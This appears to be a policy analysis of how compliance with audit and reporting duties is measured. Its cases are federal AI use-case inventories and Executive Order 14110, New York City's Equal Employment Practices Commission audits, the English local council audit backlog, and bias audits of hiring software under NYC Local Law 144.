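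Published accounts differ on how much the number of reported AI uses has grown since 2024. Government Executive reports 105 percent growth from 1,757 uses, a starting figure that probably comes from an earlier version of OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. Brookings reports 69 percent, which fits the inventory's total of 2,133 as of January 2025. Brookings also counts only 41 agencies with AI uses in 2025, presumably because the other submissions listed none. Some of the increase reflects clearer reporting instructions rather than greater use of AI.

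The number of agencies with inventories has risen substantially, from 17 in 2022 to 56, but it is unclear what share of the agencies that owe an inventory now publish one. Dividing 56 by the study's 78 parent agencies would give 72 percent, but this is not a reliable compliance rate because the group of agencies that owe an inventory has changed. For example, the Federal Reserve Board was exempt under the 2020 order as an independent regulator but now publishes an inventory. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* cites the AI in Government Act and OMB's 2025 memorandum.

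The contents are a bigger worry. Agencies must say how they tested each high-impact use, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. Brookings found that some of this information is missing for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation. OMB's instructions on this point were explicit, so agencies cannot credibly blame vague wording. An empty box may mean only that paperwork is missing, but it could also mean that the agency never tested the system, which would be much worse for anyone whose benefits or medical care depend on it.

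### Executive Order 14110

The White House watched the deadlines in Biden's order closely and published fact sheets on its progress. Researchers at Stanford HAI broke the order into 150 requirements and built a public tracker. For each requirement, they recorded what the White House claimed, what the responsible agency claimed and what outsiders could verify. They did not count a White House fact sheet alone as verification.

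| Time since the order | Requirements due | Verified as done | In progress | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) | 8 | 2 |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) | 11 | 9 |

Stanford HAI noted that at 180 days the White House said agencies had completed everything due. The White House's and the researchers' assessments may differ partly because of secrecy. For example, the Commerce Department had to require companies developing the most powerful AI models to report on their training and safety tests. The White House declared this done in January 2024. The researchers left it at "in progress" because the department hadn't said which companies had to report, and it would continue collecting and evaluating the information. Commerce may well have been receiving reports that nobody outside could see.

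GAO again had better access. Its September 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined 13 of the order's requirements and found all of them fully implemented. However, GAO had chosen requirements with clear products and deadlines that had already passed. Six central bodies, such as OMB and OPM, were responsible for them, and the tasks included convening a council and drawing up initial recruitment plans. Operating departments with many other duties face a harder job.

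The 71 percent for the 2023 order isn't directly comparable with the 27 percent for the earlier measures, because the first figure covers only requirements that had fallen due, while the second includes vague instructions with no date. Of all 150 requirements in the 2023 order, agencies had carried out 54, or 36 percent. That was still better than their earlier record, since they did it in six months and had had between two and four years to carry out the earlier measures.

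Attention from the White House probably explains a good part of this. OMB's memorandum is the strongest evidence, since OMB had failed for two years to issue it as a statute required, but produced a draft within weeks once it became a presidential priority. A president's signature can't be enough by itself, because two of the three earlier measures were also presidential orders. Follow-up matters too, and in the fact sheets the White House publicly committed to reporting whether each task was finished.

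Better drafting is the other possible explanation. Stanford HAI credits the 2023 order with clearer tasks, named owners, deadlines and reporting requirements, and also cites public pressure. These all arrived together, and no comparison in the record separates their effects. Some of the drafting also resulted from attention, since someone senior had to care enough to assign each task to a named official.

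This attention did not extend to every agency or duty. The Small Business Administration did not publish its inventory at any point in 2024, even as the White House was issuing its fact sheets. OPM completed its selected tasks under the new order, but by May 2024 it still had not created or updated the job category for AI work, almost two years after the statutory deadline.

The researchers last updated the tracker in June 2024, when many of the requirements were not yet due, so it doesn't give a final completion rate. On 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded the order, which ended agencies' unfinished duties under it unless another law imposed them. Agencies still had to publish their inventories because a statute required it.

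## A New York City commission that missed its audits and then caught up

The record of New York City's Equal Employment Practices Commission is a little easier to interpret than the federal agencies' records, because the commission has had to conduct the same audits for decades and the City Comptroller has counted them several times.

### The commission and its duty

A 1989 amendment to the city charter created the commission to monitor the city as an employer. The Mayor and the City Council appoint two members each, and the Mayor and the Council's Speaker jointly appoint the chair. All five serve part-time, according to the New York City Council, and a small permanent staff carries out the audits. The audits, due every four years, must cover each agency's efforts to give women and minorities a fair chance, among other things.

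The Equal Employment Practices Commission's *Annual Report 2016* describes how an audit proceeds. The staff notify the agency, survey and interview its employees, and review its records. The commissioners vote on a final determination, which lists what the agency must correct. The staff then monitor the agency for up to six months to check whether it makes the corrections. An audit could therefore count as done when it opens, when the commissioners issue the final determination, or when monitoring ends. The commission and the Comptroller later disagreed about when an audit counts as done.

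### A shortfall that went back years

The Comptroller's audits give these figures for each four-year period:

| Period | Agencies due an audit | Agencies audited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | 156 | 102 | 65% |
| 2009–2012 (count taken in June 2011) | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| 2013–2016 | 141 | 114 | 81% |
| 2018–2021 | 143 | 143 | 100% |
| 2022–2025 (count taken in July 2025) | 144 | 124 | 86% |

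The first row comes from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Compliance of the Equal Employment Practices Commission* (2009), which noted that the Comptroller's last few audits had raised the same concern. The commission blamed a lack of staff. It had to audit about 40 agencies a year with eight full-time employees, four of them auditors, and estimated that it needed eleven, including six auditors.

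There was some evidence for this. The Council gave the commission an extra $97,000 in fiscal year 2007, which paid for two junior auditors, and the number of agencies audited rose from 16 in 2005 to 33 in 2007. Six of the 33 were community colleges that the commission covered in its audit of the City University. But the commission also reorganised its staff that year to free more people for audits, so the money doesn't explain the whole increase.

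In 2009, the New York City Comptroller recommended that the commission keep asking for money and give priority to the agencies it had skipped. The Comptroller's *Follow-up Audit Report on the Compliance of the Equal Employment Practices Commission* (2011) recorded both recommendations as implemented. The commission had asked for money repeatedly and had audited nearly all the skipped agencies, but it hadn't received the money. With five-eighths of the new audit period gone, it had audited only 29 percent of the agencies, and the auditors expected it to fall short again.

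The unfinished work included audits of the Mayor's Office and the City Council, which the commission had opened in October 2006. The commission's executive director said that they had been "postponed", although its annual plans still listed them as in progress. The commission was asking the Mayor and the Council for money throughout this period, which is a conflict of interest. The delays may have had nothing to do with this conflict, since 70 other agencies were still waiting for an audit to begin.

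### The 2020 audit and the commission's defence

In April 2020 the Comptroller reported that the commission had failed to audit 27 agencies from 2013 to 2016. The commission's annual audit plans for those years had left out 33 of the 141 agencies. At least six of the 33 were audited anyway, but if the plans omit almost a quarter of the agencies, the staff will probably miss some of them however hard they work. A staff shortage could also explain the omissions, if the planners left out agencies they knew they couldn't reach.

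The Equal Employment Practices Commission's annual reports did not disclose that 27 agencies had gone without an audit. Its *2015 Annual Report* claimed that the commission had built a "robust, progressive, and sustainable foundation" for fulfilling its charter duties. A year later, the commission wrote that it had "met and exceeded" the four-year mandate. On the same page, it complained that 13 of the 25 agencies it had notified at the start of its 2016 plan had asked for extensions, and that granting them had disrupted its schedule. A careful reader might have suspected a problem from that complaint.

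The Comptroller's auditors found that the reported figures didn't match the commission's own files, and officials could not explain the differences. The commission may have been counting a different set of years and believed its claim, so the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive the Mayor and the Council.

This was the commission's main defence. It disagreed with two of the audit's three recommendations, which were to ask the city's Law Department when an audit counts as complete and to report its compliance accurately. It took no clear position on the third, to plan its audits better. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Report to the Mayor and City Council on City Comptroller Audit Operations* (2021), the commission later argued that all three were "nullified" because its cycle had run from 2012 to 2015 and the auditors had wrongly treated the final determination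 as the end of an audit.

The argument about the cycle is weak. The Comptroller replied that the commission's officials had agreed to the 2013–2016 period when the audit began. The commission had also called 2009–2012 the "current audit period" in its 2011 response to the New York City Comptroller, so the next one would begin in 2013. Moving the cycle back a year would excuse the commission only if it had audited all 27 agencies in 2012.

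The commission's other objection doesn't help its case much either. It had been treating an audit as open until monitoring ended, which is after the final determination, so by that standard its audits would usually take longer to complete.

Both sides read the charter fairly leniently. It requires an audit "at least once every four years", but under fixed four-year periods an agency can be audited at the start of one period and the end of the next, almost eight years apart. The gap could be even longer in this case because 2017 fell outside every period. An agency audited in January 2013 and again in December 2021 would count as covered in both periods.

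### Catching up

The New York City Comptroller returned in October 2024 and published a follow-up audit a year later. By then the commission had audited all 27 agencies it had missed. For 2018 to 2021, it had issued 146 final determinations covering all 143 agencies. The numbers differ because it audited four agencies twice and covered one small body in another agency's audit. One of the four was the City Council, whose earlier audit had stalled for years.

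The annual reports had also become more accurate. Every agency the commission listed as audited had a final determination on file, and the auditors found only small errors, such as one audit missing from the 2022 report.

The follow-up appeared almost three months before the next cycle closed on 31 December 2025, so the Comptroller could say only that the commission was on track. Twenty of the 144 planned audits had no final determination by July. At the commission's average pace since the start of 2022, slightly under three audits a month, these would have taken about seven months, and the commission had five. But 26 of the 33 audits planned for 2025 were of community boards, small neighbourhood bodies that generally take less time to audit. The forecast was therefore reasonable, but it does not show that the commission finished.

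Whether the commission met its duty also depends on when an audit counts as complete. In January 2025, with less than a year left, its executive director suggested to the board that opening an audit within the four years should be enough. The commission could then have met its duty by sending 20 letters that December. The auditors asked the commission to consult the Law Department, as they had recommended in 2020. The department advised that it was reasonable to treat an audit as complete when the commission issues the final determination.

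### How much the Comptroller's audit had to do with it

According to the Comptroller, the commission improved how it works by setting timelines for each task, writing manuals and templates, holding introductory sessions for agencies, and shortening the monitoring period. It also began planning around the final determination, which it aims to issue in the same calendar year that an audit opens.

Many of these changes came too late to explain the recovery in 2018–2021. Of the manuals, checklists and flowcharts that the auditors reviewed, most of those with dates are from 2023, although earlier versions may have existed. The legal advice came in 2025. The commission was already introducing its audit-tracking software in 2015 and 2016, so the software could not have been a response to the 2020 audit.

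The 2020 audit appeared 27 months into the four-year cycle. The commission had completed more audits than it planned in 2019, so it was making good progress before the Comptroller published anything. The auditors may have influenced it earlier, because the audit's reference number suggests that they started work in the year to June 2019, and an overseer has a reason to put its files in order when it knows auditors are examining them. It would help to know when the commission audited the 27 missed agencies, but the Comptroller says only that it did so in "subsequent periods".

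More staff is another possible cause. The commission had eight positions and a budget of $744,000 in 2011. By March 2025 it had funding for 15 positions and a budget of about $1.6 million, a substantial increase even after inflation, according to citymeetings.nyc's *EEPC budget overview and committee focus areas* (2025). However, the organisation chart in the commission's 2016 report already shows about a dozen staff posts, more than the eleven it had once said it needed, and the commission still missed 27 agencies. Some of the new posts were in a research unit rather than in auditing. The commission then lost many employees during the pandemic but still completed the 2018–2021 cycle.

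Better planning probably explains part of the difference. The original plans for 2018–2021 omitted only three agencies, which the commission later added and audited, and those for 2022–2025 omitted none. Complete plans were the Comptroller's first recommendation, but the commission had presumably drawn up much of the 2018–2021 plan before receiving it.

The commission eventually carried out all three recommendations after resisting them, which agencies rarely do. In a report on fiscal year 2024, the New York City Comptroller found that agencies had wholly or partly implemented only 12 percent of the recommendations they had rejected since January 2022. But the commission's compliance is weak evidence that the recommendations caused its recovery. Two of the three amounted to obeying the charter and reporting truthfully on whether it had, so a commission that recovered for entirely different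 reasons would have satisfied both.

The 2020 audit therefore probably reinforced a recovery that had already begun. The Comptroller had reported the shortfall since at least 2009 without ending it, which is some evidence that a second-tier audit isn't enough by itself. The 2020 audit's influence is clearer on narrower matters. The commission replaced its own definition of a completed audit with the Comptroller's, and it sought legal advice only when the auditors asked it to. Without the audit, the Mayor and the Council might also have kept believing that the commission had met its mandate in 2016.

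### What a completed audit involves

The Comptroller's tally shows that the commission finished its audits, but not how thorough they were. It counts the Police Department the same as a community board with five or fewer employees, and 59 of the 141 agencies in 2013–2016 were community boards. An overseer that is behind can therefore raise its count with the least work by auditing the smallest bodies first.

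It can also make the audits lighter. In 2011 the commission extended its "desk audits" from agencies with fewer than 15 employees to those with fewer than 150. A desk audit relies on a questionnaire and documents the agency submits, and takes up to two months. A full audit, with interviews and surveys, could take four months or longer. Using desk audits for small agencies may be a sensible use of scarce staff, but it means that scrutiny doesn't rise as much as the number of audits.

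The commission audits agencies against the same 20 standards throughout the 2022–2025 cycle, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Detailed explanation of EEPC's 20 auditing standards* (2025). Many of them concern whether a procedure or an official exists. For example, an agency must distribute its equal-opportunity policy, train the people who recruit staff, and designate a career counsellor. It could meet the last of these requirements even if nobody consulted the counsellor. Other standards are more demanding, such as the requirement that an agency assess whether its methods of selecting staff are fair.

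The commission finds faults when it audits agencies, and it follows them up. From 2022 to 2024 it ordered 395 corrective actions, a little under four per audit, and the Comptroller found that agencies had satisfactorily carried out 353 of them. The other 42 were at four agencies that the commission was still monitoring. The most common problem was a lack of training for people involved in hiring. Testing whether the commission misses serious faults would have required repeating some of the audits, but the Comptroller's auditors mainly checked that determinations existed and matched the commission's records.

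Outsiders can't easily judge the quality. When the Comptroller's auditors looked, the commission had posted none of the 124 determinations from the current cycle on its website, and 10 of the 40 they sampled from the previous one were missing. The commission's 2020 findings on how the Fire Department handled sexual harassment, for example, were not there. Officials said that a crash at the city's records department had broken their links, and that updating the website became less of a priority after they lost staff in the pandemic.

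## English council audits and the shortage of auditors

The New York commission fell behind on audits that its own staff conducted. Councils in England must publish accounts every year and have an independent auditor examine them, so they have less control over whether they meet their duty. For the financial year 2022–23, about 1 percent of councils and similar bodies published audited accounts by the original deadline.

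### A deadline for councils but not for auditors

The Accounts and Audit Regulations 2015 set a date by which a council must publish its accounts with the auditor's opinion on whether they give a true and fair view of its finances. A council that has no opinion by then must publish a notice explaining why. The regulations set no explicit deadline for the auditor, according to *Progress update* (2023) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament. If an audit firm runs six months late, the council is therefore the one that misses the deadline.

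The Audit Commission, a public body, was responsible for these audits until 2015. Local Government Lawyer's *Spending watchdog warns on backlog of audit opinions in local government* says that Eric Pickles, the minister who abolished the Commission, looked forward to "armchair auditors", members of the public who would hold councils to account. Several organisations now share the Commission's old role. Private firms do the audits. A council may hire a firm itself, but almost all let a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) choose the firm and set the fee under multi-year contracts. The NAO writes the code that auditors follow. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which also regulates company audits, inspects the largest council audits, and an accountancy institute inspects the rest.

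### From 97 percent to 1 percent

| Accounts for | Deadline for publishing | Audited in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 30 September 2016 | 97% |
| 2016–17 | 30 September 2017 | 95% |
| 2017–18 | 31 July 2018 | 87% |
| 2018–19 | 31 July 2019 | 57% |
| 2019–20 | 30 November 2020 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | 30 September 2021 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | 30 November 2022 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 30 September 2023 | 1% |

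The last figure comes from PSAA's *February 2026 audit opinion data* and the others from the NAO. The two sources agree for the four years they both cover, but the NAO took its figures from PSAA, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The figures include police and fire authorities as well as councils.

The share of council audits finished on time had already fallen to 57 percent by July 2019, before the pandemic made things worse. A shorter timetable explains part of that early decline. From 2017–18 the government brought the deadline forward, hoping that earlier accounts would interest the public more, and this cut the time for auditing draft accounts from three months to two. But auditors had four months for the 2021–22 accounts and still finished only 12 percent on time.

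By then old audits were taking up their time. Of the 632 opinions overdue at the end of November 2022, 221 were for earlier years, including one for 2015–16. The backlog eventually reached almost 1,000 audits, according to ICAEW's *Hundreds of local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2025). (ICAEW is the accountancy institute that inspects the smaller audits.)

### Why auditors fell behind

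Low fees are one cause. When PSAA awarded contracts in 2017, half of each bidder's score depended on price. The contracts took effect with the 2018–19 accounts, when the on-time rate fell by 30 percentage points. In 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found that the fees were no longer related to the cost of the work. PSAA reduced the weight of price to 20 percent in its next tender, in 2022, and told councils to expect fees to rise by 150 percent.

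Few firms wanted to audit English councils. After the 2017 tender, two firms held 70 percent of the market by value, so losing either would probably have left tens of billions of pounds of public spending unaudited for some time. The 2022 tender attracted three new firms, but two others left, raising the total from five to six. The first round of bids covered only 96.5 percent of the work, so Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA) had to run a hurried second round. Higher fees therefore helped, but the number of bidders stayed small.

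Firms also lacked qualified people. Only a "key audit partner", an auditor with a special licence, can sign off a council's accounts, and the committee found that most of these partners were over 50. Between spring 2021 and the NAO's report in January 2023, 20 new partners joined the register but the total rose only from 98 to 99, so about 19 must have left. These partners also audit NHS bodies. The shortage can't be fixed quickly with money, because a partner needs years of experience. Any law that requires outside audits risks a similar shortage, including the state laws on frontier AI that call for them.

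PSAA's *If you can't deliver improved timeliness of audits* points out that councils were also short of finance staff. Poor draft accounts take longer to audit. The NAO had no published data on how good or punctual councils' drafts were, so it is unclear how much of the delay was the councils' fault.

Each audit also took more work. After several large companies failed, the FRC pressed auditors to do better, and in January 2022 it issued its first fine over a council audit, for £250,000. Audit firms responded by checking more. Councils had meanwhile taken on more complicated and commercial activities, which needed closer examination anyway.

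People disagree about how much of this extra work was worthwhile. The Public Accounts Committee thought the work on property valuations was disproportionate to the risks. A council is unlikely to sell its offices or swimming pools, so their exact value seldom matters much to residents. PSAA (2023) called more proportionate requirements an "absolute pre-requisite" for a sustainable system, though PSAA had also awarded the contracts whose fees proved too low. But the FRC inspected 20 audits of councils and NHS bodies in 2022 and judged that six needed more than limited improvements. It warned that it had picked riskier audits, so the share across all audits may be lower, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about checking less.

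Finally, nobody was in charge of the whole system. Sir Tony Redmond's official review in 2020 proposed a single body to award contracts, write the code and regulate the auditors. The government refused and said that a new regulator, due to replace the FRC, would lead the system. By 2022 it still hadn't created that regulator and didn't expect to before 2024. A single leader couldn't have supplied more auditors, but it might have noticed that the government was shortening the timetable while PSAA was rewarding low bids and the FRC was demanding more work.

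The official reviews support all five causes. Research for Action, a research group, also blamed the closure of the Audit Commission itself in evidence to Parliament, but the reviews are more cautious about that claim. Auditors finished 97 and 95 percent of audits on time in the first two years after the closure, which counts against an immediate effect. But a delayed effect is plausible, because the closure led to both the 2017 contracts and the division of responsibilities.

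### Cut-off dates and disclaimers

In July 2024 a new government announced legal cut-off dates, known as backstops, for publishing audited accounts. Councils had to publish all accounts up to 2022–23 by 13 December 2024, the 2023–24 accounts by 28 February 2025 and the 2024–25 accounts by 27 February 2026. Later dates run to November 2028.

Because of the dates, an auditor who had not finished the work had little choice but to sign a disclaimer, which states that the auditor could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion. A qualified opinion is milder and means that the accounts are reliable apart from specified matters. An unmodified, or "clean", opinion means that the auditor has no such reservations.

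At the first cut-off, 84 percent of bodies published their accounts, according to the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*. PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2025) and PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2026) give the results of the next two:

| Result at the cut-off date | 2023–24 accounts | 2024–25 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean opinion | 180 (39%) | 183 (40%) |
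| Disclaimer because of the cut-off | 216 (47%) | 188 (41%) |
| Qualified opinion because of the cut-off | 8 (2%) | 43 (9%) |
| Disclaimed or qualified for other reasons | 7 (2%) | 7 (2%) |
| No opinion yet | 48 (10%) | 36 (8%) |

A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament gives the share of disclaimers for 2024–25 as about 45 percent. PSAA's figure of 41 percent may differ only because it uses a different denominator, since the 188 disclaimers are 45 percent of the opinions that auditors had delivered.

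This is formal compliance on a large scale. For 2024–25, 92 percent of these bodies had an auditor's opinion on time, but the auditor reached a result that wasn't due to the cut-off in only 42 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent a year earlier. Unlike the dam inspector who signs last year's checklist, an auditor who disclaims openly admits that the work is incomplete. Nobody who reads the opinion should be misled, although someone who reads only the publication rate might be.

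A disclaimer also affects later years. Suppose an auditor disclaims a council's accounts that show reserves of £50 million. The next year's auditor checks all the new transactions and confirms a surplus of £2 million. The council now reports £52 million, but nobody has verified the first £50 million, so the auditor still can't vouch for the total. South Norfolk Council said its 2024–25 accounts, which it approved a week before the cut-off, were disclaimed because audits in earlier years were incomplete. Getting from a disclaimer back to a clean opinion may take several years, according to PSAA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*.

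PSAA explains that ministers confirmed firms would be paid for work they had done in good faith, even if the audit ended in a disclaimer. That is probably fair to the firms, many of which had done substantial work, but it means a council can pay for an audit and get no assurance from it.

The cut-off dates can still reasonably be defended. With so few auditors, finishing every old audit properly would have made the new ones late too, and in 2024 few people needed a verified balance sheet from 2019. The cut-offs reduced the backlog to 70 opinions across all years by the end of February 2026, but did not by themselves increase the supply of auditors. The government publishes lists of the bodies that miss the cut-offs, whereas a British company that files its accounts late is fined automatically.

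### The accounts of the whole public sector

The Treasury combines the accounts of more than 10,000 public organisations into the Whole of Government Accounts, which the NAO audits. In November 2024 the NAO disclaimed the 2022–23 accounts, the first time it had done so. The NAO's *Spending watchdog disclaims government's accounts for the first time* attributed this to the backlog of council audits. Only 43 of England's 426 local authorities had submitted reliable accounts, and 187 had sent nothing, according to City AM's *Spending watchdog refuses to sign off on government accounts*.

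The next year was no better. Eichler's *Council audit backlog prevents national accounts sign off* (2025) reported that 16 of 407 councils supplied adequate audited data, 224 supplied unaudited data and 167 sent none. In June 2026, the NAO issued a third disclaimer, for 2024–25. More councils had sent figures, but only 5 percent had submitted audited accounts on time, according to Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (2026).

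These percentages are far below the share of councils with clean opinions. One reason may be that the Treasury had already relaxed its rules to reduce auditors' workload. In 2022 it raised the size threshold above which councils had to provide audited figures, a change it expected to exempt 159 organisations.

The shortage of council auditors has left Parliament without assurance about the finances of the state as a whole. It has also delayed individual departments' accounts. Staff at some Ministry of Justice agencies belong to the local government pension scheme, so the NAO can't certify the ministry's accounts until local auditors have checked the scheme's figures.

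### The Local Audit Office

Ministers had hoped to confine most disclaimers to the first two years of the cut-offs. In a December 2025 statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), they conceded that this would not happen and said that progress had been slower than expected. The rise in qualified opinions shows that auditors are recovering some assurance. EY's *From reset to recovery* also reports substantial progress at most of the councils that EY audits. EY has an interest in reporting progress, but it acknowledges that most of the councils that met the cut-off still received disclaimers.

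The government has now accepted much of what Redmond proposed. The English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026 created the Local Audit Office, which will appoint and oversee councils' auditors and set their standards. It opened at the start of December 2026 and will take on its responsibilities in stages until April 2027, according to *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026). Ministers can ask it to examine councils whose accounts are inadequate or persistently late, and the public will see a summary of its findings.

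PSAA's staff expect to transfer to the new office, and Bill Butler already chairs both bodies. He told MPs in June 2026 that local audit had left "intensive care" but was still in "high dependency" (Lepper, 2026, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*). The overlap should preserve expertise, but people who ran the old contracts will help judge how well those contracts worked.

The timetable is still unsettled. On 30 November 2026 the local government ministry (MHCLG) published *Overhauling the local audit system*, which consults on deadlines for the 2028–29 and 2029–30 accounts. The next cut-off, for the 2025–26 accounts, is 31 January 2027.

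The Act also addresses the shortage directly by allowing the office to carry out audits itself. If it does, the provisions on *Providers of audit services* require it to have independent people inspect its work and to send their reports to the Secretary of State. Audits by the office could reduce councils' dependence on six private firms. But the office would have to recruit from the same small pool of qualified auditors, at least until it trains more, so it could easily take staff from the firms without increasing the number of audits completed.

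## New York City's law on audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain yearly bias audits of certain hiring software. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers the software it uses, and the city has no list of employers that owe an audit. English ministers, by contrast, know which councils owe audits, so they can publish a list of those that miss them.

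The City Council passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, twice postponed the start while it wrote the detailed rules, and the law took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other government had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before.

### What employers must do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and must post a summary on their websites. They must also tell candidates in the city that they will use the tool and what it assesses. Candidates may ask for a different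 form of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires one.

The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost an employer $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation, so employers can't easily work out how much they could be fined.

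The main statistic in an audit is the impact ratio. For software that decides who advances, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the software advances, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 100 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 45 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9, and the men's is 1.

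Some software only scores people and leaves the employer to choose a cut-off. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which can miss a disparity among the people the employer selects. For example, if an employer interviews only the top tenth of scorers, almost everyone interviewed could be a man even though men and women are equally likely to score above the median. The audit would still report a ratio of 1.

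Under federal agencies' four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. If the software in the example had advanced only 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. According to Wright and colleagues, the theory behind the law is that informed candidates will avoid biased tools and employers will respond by buying fairer ones. Illinois has since taken a more direct approach. From January 2026, an employer there violates civil rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

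### Why silence doesn't prove a violation

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. In the final count, 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

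The researchers were careful not to call the other employers violators, even though these numbers look terrible. The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two banks rent the same program for scoring applicants. The first bases 60 percent of its decision on the score and 40 percent on an interview, so it needs an audit. The second reverses the weights and doesn't need one, as long as the score never overrules the interviewer. Nobody outside either bank can see the weights, and the law provides no formal way to challenge a bank's own view of them.

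If the students found nothing posted by an employer, it may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that the rules don't cover the one it has. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. It may also have complied but emailed its notices to applicants, or posted its audit on a page the students never found.

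Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The term means that someone searching an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is obeying the law or breaking it. The researchers could therefore report how many employers had visibly complied, but not how many had broken the law.

Consumer Reports also emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city, an effect of the law that a count of audits would not show.

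Even the 5 percent rate for posted audits is rough. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. But the researchers had added employers they knew had posted audits to the list they sampled from, which probably raised the rate. Most of the list consisted of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

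Interviews with auditors provide better evidence that at least some employers were breaking the law. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the audits. Posting was risky for these clients because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fine. One employer in the researchers' earlier collection had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

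### What the published audits contain

Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and several universities later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no central collection, and six people spent hundreds of hours locating and processing the audits. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

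Anyone who read the documents could see several faults. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date in 86 percent of the audits. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible because no group's selection rate can exceed the highest one. Auditors usually got this result because they interpreted the rules differently and left some groups out when choosing the comparison group.

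Most of the weaknesses were lawful, however. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, even if little or none of the data comes from its own hiring. If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data instead. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores at random. Such scores will be similar on average for men and women whether or not the tool is biased, so the audit provides no information about the tool.

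Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, or 30 percent, and their impact ratio was 0.6 instead of 0.9. If it selected all 50, the ratio was about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme case, since those applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28 percent.

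The two studies counted low ratios differently. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 percent of audits contained at least one ratio that low. Both findings can be true because an audit contains many ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, and if the nine low ones were spread over seven of them, more than half of those reports would also have contained one.

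Employers and vendors sometimes claimed more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias, although the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell audits and built software to help employers comply with the law, list the choice of metrics and the reliability of the data among the matters that need attention.

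### The State Comptroller's audit of the department

In December 2025, the office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how the department enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, and concluded that the enforcement was ineffective. DiNapoli is a separate official from the City Comptroller who audited the equal employment commission. The most detailed summary of the state audit is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

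The department reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. State auditors later examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. The department might have had good answers to some of these, but one problem in 32 companies is implausibly few, given that Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find a required date in 86 percent of the audits they read.

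The choice of companies was a bigger limitation. The department took all 32 from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled. Such a review can find careless audits, but it would miss an employer that uses a biased tool and posts nothing.

Otherwise, the department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports two in two years. Timko and Schmidt and the National Law Review give no figure but also say the number was very low.

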